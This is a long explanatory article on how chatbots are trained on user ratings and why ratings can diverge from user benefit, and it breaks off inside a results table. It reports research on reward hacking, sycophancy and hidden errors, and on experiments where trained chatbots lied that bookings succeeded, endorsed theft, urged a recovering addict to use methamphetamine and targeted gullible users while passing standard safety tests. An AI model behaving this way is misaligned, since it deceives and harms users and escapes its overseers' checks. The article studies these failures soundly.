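# Training AI chatbots on user feedback: what it does for users and for the companies that sell them

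## How user ratings and selected examples become training signals

An AI chatbot starts as a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Its developer then trains it further to answer questions and hold a conversation. This training continues after release, with developers using judgements about earlier answers to steer each new version. Users and paid raters supply these judgements, and the developer's own staff pick out conversations worth imitating. It is an open question whether this training makes users better off or mostly raises the numbers a company watches.

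Suppose a tenant asks ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to draft a letter to her landlord about a broken boiler, then clicks the thumbs-up under the draft. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may then train on the entire conversation, even if she has opted out of training. The conversation could serve as an example answer to imitate, a rating to learn from, or just a realistic request for the next model to practise answering, but OpenAI does not specify which. OpenAI does not train on content from business accounts by default.

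### From the click to the next model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew an update that flattered users, describes how the company updates ChatGPT. Training starts with a model that can already continue any text. OpenAI first fine-tunes it on example answers written by people or existing models, which makes the model more likely to produce those answers.

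The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and OpenAI adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This stage produces too many answers for people to read, so developers typically use a reward model, a second model trained on past ratings to predict how a person would rate a new answer. The tenant never sees the thousands of practice letters, which the reward model scores by predicting whether someone like her would have approved.

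OpenAI combines several such scores, which measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. OpenAI also decides how much weight each score gets, which shapes the resulting model.

A reward model makes mistakes, and a chatbot trained hard against it will find them. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. In symbols, training maximises

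average of r(x, y) − β · KL(new model ‖ starting model)

where x is the prompt, y the answer and r the reward model's score. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how differently the two models spread their probability over possible answers, and β sets the price of drifting. Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, an explainer from a company that hosts open models, describes what can happen without the penalty: the chatbot starts to produce gibberish that scores well. That is a crude case of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward by exploiting flaws in the measure instead of giving better answers. The penalty is good at stopping gibberish because gibberish is very unlike what the starting model writes. A slightly warmer or more agreeable tone is a much smaller departure and may cost little. OpenAI's account of ChatGPT does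 not mention the penalty, though the company used one in earlier published work.

Before release, OpenAI runs the candidate model through test sets and safety checks, and staff chat with it to see how it feels. Finally, it runs an A/B test, a live experiment in which it randomly assigns users to different versions of a product. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference between them is probably due to the version. But the test only shows differences in what the company measures, which here includes thumbs ratings, picks between two answers side by side, and usage patterns. Thumbs ratings can therefore be used twice, as a reward during training and as evidence in the decision to launch. If people click thumbs-up for a bad reason, those clicks will still count in the new model's favour in the A/B test.

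### Who does the judging

Modern chatbots learned how to respond to users from annotators, people paid to rate or rewrite model answers under written guidelines. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to help turn GPT-3, an OpenAI model that only continued text, into the instruction-following InstructGPT. The team first fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers to about 13,000 prompts. To train the reward model, it used about 33,000 prompts and had contractors rank four to nine answers at a time. Ranking is efficient because nine ranked answers yield 36 pairwise comparisons. The reinforcement learning stage then used 31,000 customer prompts without human labels, relying only on the reward model's scores and a drift penalty.

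The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of a GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. That alone would only show that the model had learned to please its raters, but Ouyang and colleagues also measured how often the models made up information, which is closer to a measure of usefulness. On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT did so in 21% of cases, against 41% for GPT-3.

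The contractors mostly spoke English and lived in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. They hadn't written the prompts, so they had to guess what the customer wanted. A contractor can tell that the boiler letter is polite and complete but doesn't know that this landlord ignores polite letters. The researchers decided what counted as good by writing the guidelines and settling borderline cases in a shared chat room. One guideline told contractors to reward humility about uncertain facts. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this is partly why InstructGPT replied that there was no way to accurately predict what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin.

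Annotators are expensive. In 2022, Hugging Face said written answers cost the most, since good ones often require hiring part-time staff. Preference labels were cheaper, but the roughly 50,000 needed for a typical reward model still cost more than most university labs could afford.

Users rate responses for free, and they know what they wanted. For this reason, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Meta's account of training its chatbot on heart reactions, that annotators are a poor substitute for the public. But few users leave ratings. About 0.1% of the Meta chatbot's messages received a heart, and those hearts represent only the people who click, on the occasions when they feel like it. The company has the final say about what counts as good, because it chooses which user signals to train on and how heavily to weight them.

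A curated dataset is a set of example conversations or comparisons that the developer has selected or written. The developer openly decides what goes into it. Users have no say in the selection, even if they wrote half of every conversation. Building the dataset takes staff time, or computing time if another model writes the examples, and it reflects what users want only as the developer imagines it.

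A company that controls the standard can still get results it didn't intend. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces a surge in mentions of goblins in ChatGPT's answers to a reward designed to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without those words.

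### Turning reactions into numbers

User feedback is any signal about an answer that comes from the person using the product. Explicit signals are given on purpose, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, a heart, a written comment, or a choice between two answers. Implicit signals are behaviour that the company treats as feedback, such as continuing the chat, the tone of the next message, returning the next day, or keeping a suggested edit. (Han and colleagues call hearts implicit, but users tap them on purpose.) Implicit signals are far more plentiful but harder to interpret. A tenant who asked for a letter about the boiler might send a second message because the first letter was so good that they want another, or because it was useless.

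The form of the signal decides which mathematics a developer can use. Annotators usually compare answers to the same prompt, and the standard tool for comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a score r and sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the person did choose A, the training loss is

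loss = −log σ(r(A) − r(B))

With scores of 2 for A and 1 for B, the model gives A a 73% chance and the loss is 0.31. If it had scored them the other way round, the loss would be 1.31, and training would push the scores harder towards the right order. Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding five points to both changes neither the chance nor the loss.

A thumbs-up has no B. The tenant saw one letter and reacted to it, and the letter she would have liked less does not exist. A company can show users two answers and ask them to choose, but that interrupts them, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide, describes most feedback in practice as unpaired thumbs on single answers. For these a developer can train the reward model as an ordinary yes-or-no classifier. It predicts the probability p of a positive reaction, and the loss is binary cross-entropy:

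loss = −[t · log p + (1 − t) · log(1 − p)]

Here t is 1 if the reaction was positive and 0 if it was not. A prediction of 0.9 produces a loss of 0.11 if the user gives a thumbs-up and 2.30 if not. Meta's system uses Bradley–Terry loss for annotators' comparisons and cross-entropy loss for heart reactions.

Single reactions bring two problems that comparisons avoid. First, it is unclear how to label an answer that gets no reaction. Han and colleagues label every answer without a heart as 0, although most users who left no heart probably had no complaint. Second, some prompts attract clicks whatever the answer. Someone who has just written "thank you, you saved my day" is likely to click on any reply. When a person compares two answers to the same prompt, their mood affects both scores equally and cancels out, but a single click reflects both the mood and the quality of the answer. If cheerful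 answers mostly follow cheerful prompts, the reward model may learn to score cheerful answers higher, even if the users' mood led to the clicks.

A developer can also skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method, adjusts the chatbot straight from pairs of answers. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, worked out a counterpart for single labels, Kahneman–Tversky optimization. For each answer, let r now be the logarithm of how much more probable the new model makes it than the starting model did, and let z be a running estimate of how far the new model has drifted overall. Then

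loss for a good answer = λ_D · (1 − σ(β(r − z)))

loss for a bad answer = λ_U · (1 − σ(β(z − r)))

A good answer has to gain probability relative to the general drift. If the model raises r through broad changes, z rises too and the loss barely moves, so the model has to learn what is specifically good about the answer. Because σ flattens out at both ends, examples whose r is very far from z have almost no effect on training. This protects against misclicks, but training may also ignore correct examples that are hard to learn.

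The weights λ_D and λ_U correct for an imbalance between good and bad labels. If bad labels outnumber good ones ten to one, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving each good label 10 to 15 times the weight. The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people feel losses more keenly than equal gains. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* explains it as giving a thumbs-down more influence than a thumbs-up. But both weights default to 1, and giving good examples slightly more weight generally worked better.

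KTO matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. On one 7-billion-parameter model, KTO still beat DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples. This is decent evidence that a developer can train a model without paired comparisons. It is weaker evidence about clicks, because the labels came from existing preference datasets that the team had split into single judgements, not from a live chatbot. Ethayarajh and colleagues also warn that where people disagree, KTO's default setting favours the majority.

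### Liking, engagement, commercial return and user benefit

A thumbs-up records that someone liked an answer when they read it. Engagement is how many people use a product, how often and how much. One common measure is retention, the share of users still active after a set period. Meta's researchers counted users as retained if they were active between days 8 and 14 after their first day. Commercial return is what the company earns, for example from subscriptions or from ads, which OpenAI's *Data Controls FAQ* mentions for places where ChatGPT shows them. User benefit is how much better off a person is for having used the product, judged by outcomes or by the person's considered view. The tenant's benefit depends largely on whether the landlord fixes the boiler.

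Companies use the first three as proxies, measurable quantities that take the place of the one that matters. Often that is reasonable, because people tend to like, reuse and pay for things that help them. But any two of the four can come apart:

- Liking and engagement: a man asks how to reset his oven clock, is delighted with the answer, and has no reason to open the app again for a month.
- Liking and commercial return: a student on the free plan hands out hearts every evening and never pays.
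- Liking and user benefit: an applicant hears that her weak cover letter is excellent, clicks thumbs-up, and doesn't get an interview.
- Engagement and commercial return: a subscriber forgets to cancel and pays for a year without logging in.
- Engagement and user benefit: a programmer needs six messages to get a fix that a better answer would have given him in one.
- Commercial return and user benefit: someone with a cold buys the advertised remedy next to the answer, which works no better than the cheap one already in the cupboard.

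Training can raise a model's human preference ratings while lowering its benchmark scores. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models, who reported this result with direct preference optimization (DPO). Lambert also notes that people who judge answers quickly often mistake length for thoroughness, which is one reason chatbots became so wordy. He still values style, because users benefit when training makes a model more fun to use. That seems right for a bedtime story but much less so for a question about medication, where a pleasant answer can be wrong.

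In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent than about whether people did what they came for. It also wrote that it watches whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign of usefulness, and that people whom ChatGPT genuinely helps will decide to subscribe. These links between usefulness, return visits and subscriptions are plausible, but OpenAI gave no figures for any of them, and people also return out of habit. Three years earlier, Ouyang and colleagues had noted that a business customer of OpenAI might want a model that maximises time on its platform, which is not necessarily what the people using that platform want.

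## Formal arguments on why ratings and user benefit diverge

A company can want to help its users and still train a chatbot that serves them badly, because it can see their clicks and return visits but not whether the chatbot helped them. Four mathematical papers each examine one way this could happen: users may act on impulse, see only part of what the system did, change what they want over time, or like hearing that they are right. All four results depend on assumptions, and in some conditions ratings are a good guide to what benefits users.

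### When users act on impulse

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, modelled a social media platform whose only goal is to make its users happy. They compare the platform to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips, even though the guest who emptied it may have been hoping that someone would take it away.

Each user in the model has two selves. A forward-looking self decides whether to open the app and has a fair idea of what a visit is worth. An impulsive self moves on to the next item whenever the last one was tempting, and the forward-looking self can't leave until the temptation lapses. Kleinberg and colleagues count only the forward-looking self's benefit as real. Let v be the average value of an item and W the value of spending that time elsewhere. After each item, q is the chance that the user still wants more,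 and p is the chance that impulse carries them on regardless. For someone who visits at all,

average benefit of a visit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

average length of a visit = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the part of the visit the user wanted, and the second covers the part after that. With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, a visit without any impulsive pull lasts 2 items and is worth 4. If the platform makes its items more tempting but no better, a visit lasts 5 items and is worth 1 at p = 0.75, and lasts 6 items and is worth nothing at p = 0.8. Above p = 0.8, the user quits. If temptation is all the platform can vary, maximising the length of visits therefore leads it to p = 0.8, where users get nothing from them. Every A/B test along the way would show longer visits, but so would tests of a platform that raised q by offering things people wanted more of,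 which would be good for them.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that engagement and benefit can also diverge without any impulse, when content takes longer to deliver what the user came for. Their example is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. This applies easily to chatbots, since a programmer who needs six messages to get a fix wants all six. The model's impulsive self applies less well, because a feed can play the next video by itself but a chatbot user has to type something, and in their extension of the model an active choice interrupts the impulse. A reply that ends by offering to do one more thing probably makes a chatbot a little more like a feed.

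If nothing on the platform is very tempting and all of it has about the same value, maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit. A chatbot that people use for spreadsheets is probably closer to this case than one they use for company late at night. The model leaves out habit, which could make things worse. It also assumes that users correctly predict what a visit is worth, so on average nobody ends up worse off than if they had stayed away, but real people can misjudge this. Companies can still take two warning signs from the model. Extra engagement is probably bad for users if sessions get longer while fewer people visit, or if people say in surveys that they stayed longer than they wanted.

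### When users see only part of the work

Someone who rates an answer calmly and carefully can still be wrong about how the chatbot produced it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT, which reads web pages that the user never sees, after which the user rates the result.

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an AI assistant installs graphics software and the user sees only a log. If the installation fails, the assistant can let the error appear in the log or run the command so that the error is suppressed. A user who finds nothing in the log has to guess whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried. If the user tends to assume it never tried, the log with no error gets a better rating than the one that shows it, and training teaches the assistant to hide errors. They call this deceptive inflation, because the system improves its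 rating by making people overestimate its work.

Suppose a successful installation normally leaves no trace in the log. A more suspicious user, who takes the lack of a log entry to mean that nothing happened, will give a higher rating to an assistant that prints pages of detail, even though they would rather not read them. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and compare it to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving what they did last week and leaves no time to plan the next. They prove that if training on these ratings favours behaviour that is worse than the best available, that behaviour must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

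If a chatbot takes a museum's opening hours from an old web page, the user may give the answer a thumbs-up before finding the museum closed. A birthday poem carries little of this risk, because the user can read all of it before rating it.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and raters whose choices consistently follow what they believe happened. These assumptions are optimistic, so real ratings could be worse. The problem would disappear if raters knew exactly how the system tends to behave and reasoned perfectly from that knowledge, but Lang and colleagues call this unrealistic. A developer who knew what raters believed could also correct for the problem. The researchers tested this correction with a simulated rater in four small cases where ordinary training had failed. The corrected training found the best behaviour in three of them, though the researchers attributed one of those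 successes to luck. Working out what millions of users believe about answers on every subject would be much harder.

### When the system can change what users want

Kleinberg's and Lang's models both treat what the user wants as fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. If an AI system shows him some anyway, he rates the experience at −100, but it also turns him into a believer, and he rates each later exposure at +100. His ratings total +100 after the third exposure, so a system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them learns to convert him.

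Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for simplified cases in which a change to the user is permanent. If the changed user would give higher average ratings than the unchanged user ever could, a system that plans far enough ahead has an incentive to cause the change.

Training a system to optimize over a shorter period removes some of these incentives and creates others. A system trained only on immediate clicks isn't penalized for clickbait, which gets a click today but loses the user's trust next week. Training a chatbot on return visits could discourage answers that disappoint people a few days later, but it could also encourage the chatbot to make people feel they need it. Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings gives it less opportunity to influence people slowly, but still rewards flattery within a single answer, because people rate an answer after it has affected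 them.

Holding the system to what the user wanted at the start can also cause harm. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of Charlie, who approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. The paper compares eight ways of deciding which version of a person's preferences should count, and finds serious faults in all of them. Some permit influence that people would object to. Another allows influence only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no AI system, which in Bob's case leaves the system unable to do anything.

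But people often want to be changed, which is why they hire tutors and therapists. The numbers in Bob's case could also describe someone who hates opera until he learns to listen to it. The mathematics can identify an incentive to influence people, but deciding whether the influence is bad takes a separate judgement. It also doesn't show how easily a chatbot changes a real person's mind, or whether ordinary training would produce such a strategy. Experiments with simulated users address the second question directly.

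### How training amplifies a small bias

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his business plan is ready for investors, and it isn't. The chatbot can agree with him or be candid. The agreeing answer gets a thumbs-up 80% of the time and is worth −1 to him, because he goes on to embarrass himself. The candid answer gets a thumbs-up 50% of the time and is worth +2. At the start, the chatbot agrees in 20% of such conversations. (These numbers are invented.)

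If training maximises thumbs-up minus the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the ideal result has a simple form:

p(y) ∝ p0(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

Here p0 is the probability the starting model gave to answer y, p is its probability after training, r is its approval rate, and β is the price of drifting. With β = 0.1, the two answers get these weights:

agreeing: 0.2 × exp(0.8 / 0.1) ≈ 596

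candid: 0.8 × exp(0.5 / 0.1) ≈ 119

The agreeing answer's new share is 596 / (596 + 119), or about 83%. Average approval has gone from 56% to 75%, while the average benefit has fallen from 1.4 to about −0.5. Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different results:

| Case | Agreeing answers | Approval | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 20% → 83% | 56% → 75% | 1.4 → −0.5 |
| Drifting costs ten times as much (β = 1) | 20% → 25% | 56% → 58% | 1.4 → 1.2 |
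| Users prefer candour (80% approve of it, 50% of agreement) | 20% → 1% | 74% → 80% | 1.4 → 2.0 |
| The plan really is ready, so agreement is worth +3 | 20% → 83% | 56% → 75% | 2.2 → 2.8 |

In the last two cases, people approve more often of the answer that helps them more, so ratings and benefit rise together. But approval rises in every case, because the formula always moves probability towards answers with higher approval. A higher thumbs-up rate after training on thumbs is therefore poor evidence that users are better off. The clicks are also identical in the first and last cases, so a company that had only the clicks could not tell whether it was helping people with good plans or flattering people with bad ones.

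Real chatbots can agree or disagree in many ways, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes this case. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users more than the facts or their interests warrant, and the paper concentrates on agreement with false beliefs. On a given prompt, training increases such agreement exactly when the agreeing answers have a higher average value of exp(r / β) than the correcting ones.

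Gentle training favors the group of answers with the higher average reward, but hard training can favor a group because a few of its answers score very highly. Suppose every correcting answer scores 0.6, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0.5 and the other 10%, which are extremely flattering, score 0.9. Agreeing answers have the lower average, and gentle training (β = 1) reduces their share slightly, from 20% to 19%. Hard training (β = 0.1) raises it from 20% to 37%. A company that tried gentle training first could easily conclude, mistakenly, that the reward was safe.

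Shapira and colleagues trace the bias to comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. In the Bradley–Terry model, the bias depends on the average log-odds of people's choices, so strong preferences weigh more than mild ones. A majority for agreement is therefore not enough to cause the bias. If people choose agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the reward model will on average favour correction.

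To see how often reward models favour agreement, the team took factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers drew several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the rest, which were the majority. However, the chatbot that had been through full reinforcement learning was more sycophantic overall than the version before it. The theory assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and the public reward models may behave differently from one trained on a company's own thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

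Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users could well be more biased than annotators' ratings. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, and chatbot users nearly always rate answers to their own prompts. An annotator who reads a business plan, by contrast, may not share its author's faith in it. The paper does not test this conjecture, but if it is true, the bias would be a serious problem for user feedback.

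*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) makes the stronger claim that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy, because a choice between two answers cannot fully express what the rater values. Collecting more of the same biased ratings won't help, but the reward models scored correction higher than agreement on most of the prompts that Shapira and colleagues tested. This is evidence against the fault being built into all preference data.

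Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops the increase, which is a penalty on agreeing with false beliefs. In the business-plan example, the penalty is 0.3, equal to the gap in approval, and it keeps agreement at 20%. To apply it, a developer must reliably detect both the agreement and the user's mistake, which is feasible for trivia but difficult for business plans.

### Do subscriptions align interests?

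Most chatbot companies would answer that they can't stay in business by making customers worse off. OpenAI wrote in its August 2025 statement, "Our goals are aligned with yours." Subscription pricing gives this argument considerable support. A ChatGPT Plus subscriber pays $20 a month however many messages she sends, and each message uses computing power that OpenAI has to pay for. The company does best if it solves her problem quickly and she is pleased enough to renew. OpenAI similarly wrote that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, and that its agent can book a doctor's appointment without the user being in the app.

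A subscriber also knows things that no annotator does, such as how the investors reacted. She can take all of this into account when she decides whether to renew, and she can easily switch to a rival chatbot. If 80% of people who received candid answers renewed, compared with 50% of those who received flattery, training on renewals would push the chatbot towards candour, as in the third case in the table. Return visits have a similar advantage over thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, because a user who felt cheated by earlier answers can stay away.

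For everyday tasks with visible results, this argument is strong, but it supports a weaker conclusion than OpenAI's. Although users in Kleinberg and colleagues' model are free to stop visiting, maximising engagement still pushes them to the point where they are about to quit if the platform can vary only temptation. Good competitors help, because people then leave sooner. But the freedom to leave only protects users from a product that is worse than their alternatives, and doesn't ensure that they get the most helpful version the company could have built.

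It also protects them only from harms they notice. A patient who asks what her lab results mean may not be able to tell a good explanation from a confident bad one, even afterwards. OpenAI lists this as an example of helpful use, and suggests that ChatGPT can help people ask their doctor the right questions. If she takes the answer to her doctor, the doctor will check it. If the answer reassures her and she stays at home, she may renew her subscription out of gratitude, even if it was wrong. Renewal is also an imprecise signal because a single payment covers hundreds of answers, so someone who got 200 good recipes and one dangerous piece of medical advice will probably keep paying.

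Renewal rates don't reveal some harms. A junior lawyer who has ChatGPT write all his first drafts may be delighted for two years, then find that he can't draft a contract without it and needs the subscription more than ever. Measuring over a longer period would help detect advice that fails within a few months, but it would count this lawyer's dependence as success. OpenAI wrote in the same statement that it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness, beyond whether people liked an answer in the moment, so it recognises at least part of the problem.

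Switching costs make retention harder to interpret. ChatGPT's memory function picks up personal details such as names, pets and where users live, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT*. This improves its answers, but it also means that a rival has to be better by enough to justify starting again. A user who would choose another chatbot if she were new to both may stay for years, and she will appear in the company's figures as a satisfied customer.

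### Advertising

The subscription argument has little bearing on people who don't subscribe. The Decoder reports estimates from early 2025 that about 5% of ChatGPT users paid. OpenAI began showing ads to some users in the United States in February 2026. The ads appear below answers on the free plan and on Go, an $8-a-month subscription. 444.hu's *Ami elkerülhetetlen volt* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the planned ads, noted that personalised ads would be on by default but could be switched off, and that the Plus, Pro and Enterprise plans would stay free of ads.

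ChatGPT's ad business has grown quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put annualised ad revenue at $1 billion by 31 August 2026. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* later reported more than 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 in late August, and ads in 83 countries, up from 63 in September. But MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reported that agencies had complained on LinkedIn about poor results days before OpenAI's announcement.

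Advertising weakens the link between helping a user quickly and making money. If a better answer lets a free user finish in one message instead of six, OpenAI spends less on computing but loses five possible places for an ad. Longer conversations may also help it choose which ad to show. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that OpenAI's system uses a language model to work out what the user intends over several turns and to run the ad auctions.

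OpenAI says that ads don't influence answers, that it labels them clearly, and that it keeps them away from sensitive topics such as health and politics. Keeping these promises would prevent the most obvious abuse, such as recommending a mattress because its maker paid. But a company could keep them all and still prefer a version of the chatbot that holds free users' attention for longer. OpenAI committed not to do this when it said its goal "isn't to hold your attention", about six months before the first ads appeared. Its 2025 account of how it trains ChatGPT also predates the ads, so it can't be used to determine whether ad revenue now affects which versions the company launches.

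The ads can also be defended. OpenAI argues that they pay for a free service, and someone who couldn't afford a subscription may be much better off using ChatGPT with ads than not using it at all. Advertisers also need users who trust the product enough to keep coming back. And ad revenue per user is still small. In August, OpenAI had more than a billion weekly users, so ads were bringing in at most about a dollar a year from each, compared with $240 from a Plus subscriber. At that rate, OpenAI gains far more by persuading free users to subscribe than by keeping them chatting, but the incentive to keep them chatting will grow if ad revenue per user does.

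## Training experiments with simulated users and selected datasets

Carroll and colleagues proved that a chatbot can score higher by changing the people who rate it, but not whether ordinary training would lead it to do so. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this by training a small chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, some of whom liked answers that were bad for them.

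### A chatbot trained on simulated ratings

The team started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that had already been through safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model from Anthropic, wrote about 130,000 opening situations. In most settings, another copy of Llama played the user and scored each answer from 1 to 10. Language models were bad at giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down only occasionally, so the researchers treated the top-scoring sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model on these labels with KTO, let the new version talk to a fresh batch of simulated users, and repeated this until the scores stopped rising.

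In the therapy setting, users admitted to a temptation, such as drinking, gambling or theft, and wanted approval, which the chatbot learned to give. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a lottery habit, was thinking of selling medication from her pharmacy and replacing it when she won. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice. In the politics setting, users wanted agreement with their own ideology. The chatbot often agreed with them even before training, and after training it also endorsed extreme views.

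In the booking setting, the chatbot tried to reserve a flight, hotel, restaurant table or event ticket, and the booking system always returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, to carry on as if it hadn't tried yet, or to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by bringing up the weather in New York. The false claims are a clear case of what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. In the last setting, users asked whether to do something risky for the first time, such as smoking. In the simulation, those who went ahead enjoyed it and gave higher ratings later as a result. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and far more of its users went ahead.

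The researchers built much of this into the experiments. They told the simulated therapy clients to want approval, and they told the booking chatbot that users would not know about an error unless it mentioned one. They also concede that a booking tool that always fails is unrealistic, as is a world where harmful choices turn out well. The results are therefore evidence about what training does if some users reward bad advice, not evidence that real users reward it. The speed of the change is still worrying. The starting model behaved well in nearly all of the conversations, and a few rounds of training undid this, even though the method can only learn from answers that the chatbot happens to produce.

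### Targeting the few who reward bad advice

Most people with a gambling problem probably don't want a therapist to encourage their gambling. The team therefore repeated the therapy experiment with some users who rated encouragement highly and others who wanted the chatbot to discourage them. Each conversation began with notes about the user, like those a chatbot with memory keeps. The notes described users who liked encouragement as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as able to make their own decisions.

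Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to give it to them while behaving properly with the majority. Training adjusts the answers to each kind of prompt separately, and the notes about each user are part of the prompt. The majority's ratings therefore shape the chatbot's answers to similar users but do little to protect someone whose notes look different.

In one test, the researchers presented the chatbot with the same user twice, each time with different notes about him. He was a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days and was struggling to stay awake at work. When he was described as overly dependent on the chatbot, it told him to take a small dose to get through the week. When he was described as open to other ways of managing stress, it urged him not to relapse. In a scratchpad that it filled in before answering, the chatbot wrote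 that it had to validate the dependent man's beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy", although nothing in its training rewarded return visits. Williams and colleagues warn that scratchpad reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, and their instructions had pushed the chatbot hard to come up with motives.

Cues other than gullibility also work. In one variation, half the users rewarded encouragement, and they differed from the others only in liking red instead of blue. The chatbot learned to tell these groups apart faster than it had learned to spot gullible users, possibly because the word "gullible" makes a safety-trained model more careful at first. In another variation, both groups opened with the same words, so the chatbot had to infer the user's group during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with users who rewarded this and 20% with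 users who didn't. Someone who would never reward bad advice can therefore still get it because they sound like someone who would.

This kind of targeting is mostly a risk of training on user feedback. A chatbot normally has no information about the annotator who will rate its answer, so it can learn what works on annotators in general but not on a particular type of person.

### Safety data, filters and standard tests

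A company that anticipated this problem would probably add safety data. Williams and colleagues added two public datasets comparing safer and less safe answers to the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful therapy answers, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples.

Filtering worked better, though not reliably. The team used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to filter out harmful conversations, whatever rating the user had given. They tried asking it a simple question about harm, giving it a long list of principles, having it score harm on a five-point scale, and turning the rejected conversations into thumbs-down examples. Each method helped in some settings, but none was clearly best.

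In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about reservations, but the chatbot learned to steer people away from booking instead. The judge often failed to filter this out, although the team had explicitly told it that users couldn't see the errors and that hiding them was deception. In the therapy and politics settings, the judge removed most of the bad conversations. The chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained, because training favours the highest-scoring answers that pass the filter.

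The team then ran standard safety tests on the trained chatbots. Two came from 2023 work on sycophancy by Sharma and colleagues. One checks whether a chatbot changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a wrong one, and the other whether it judges a poem or an argument more favourably when the user claims to like it. A third test measures toxic language. Scores often barely changed, even for chatbots whose simulated users had all rewarded bad behaviour. They didn't change at all for the therapy chatbot that had learned to target 2% of its users. Adding safety data improved the scores, but the therapy chatbot stayed harmful.

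Quiz questions may not reveal how a chatbot treats dependent users, because they don't come with notes about such a user. Reading real conversations would be a better check, but if 2% of users are affected, a tester who reads 50 conversations at random has more than a one-in-three chance of seeing none from those users. Williams and colleagues recommend closely examining flagged conversations of the kind used in training, which only the company can do.

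### Training for sales, votes and clicks

The simulated users in these experiments asked for something harmful. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied a more ordinary goal, winning over an audience. They had two small open models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Each model wrote two versions of each item, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the version that most of the simulated people preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They told the models to stay truthful and used GPT-4o to check the messages against the source material.

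These are the results for the method that included comments:

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Messages with false or misleading claims |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
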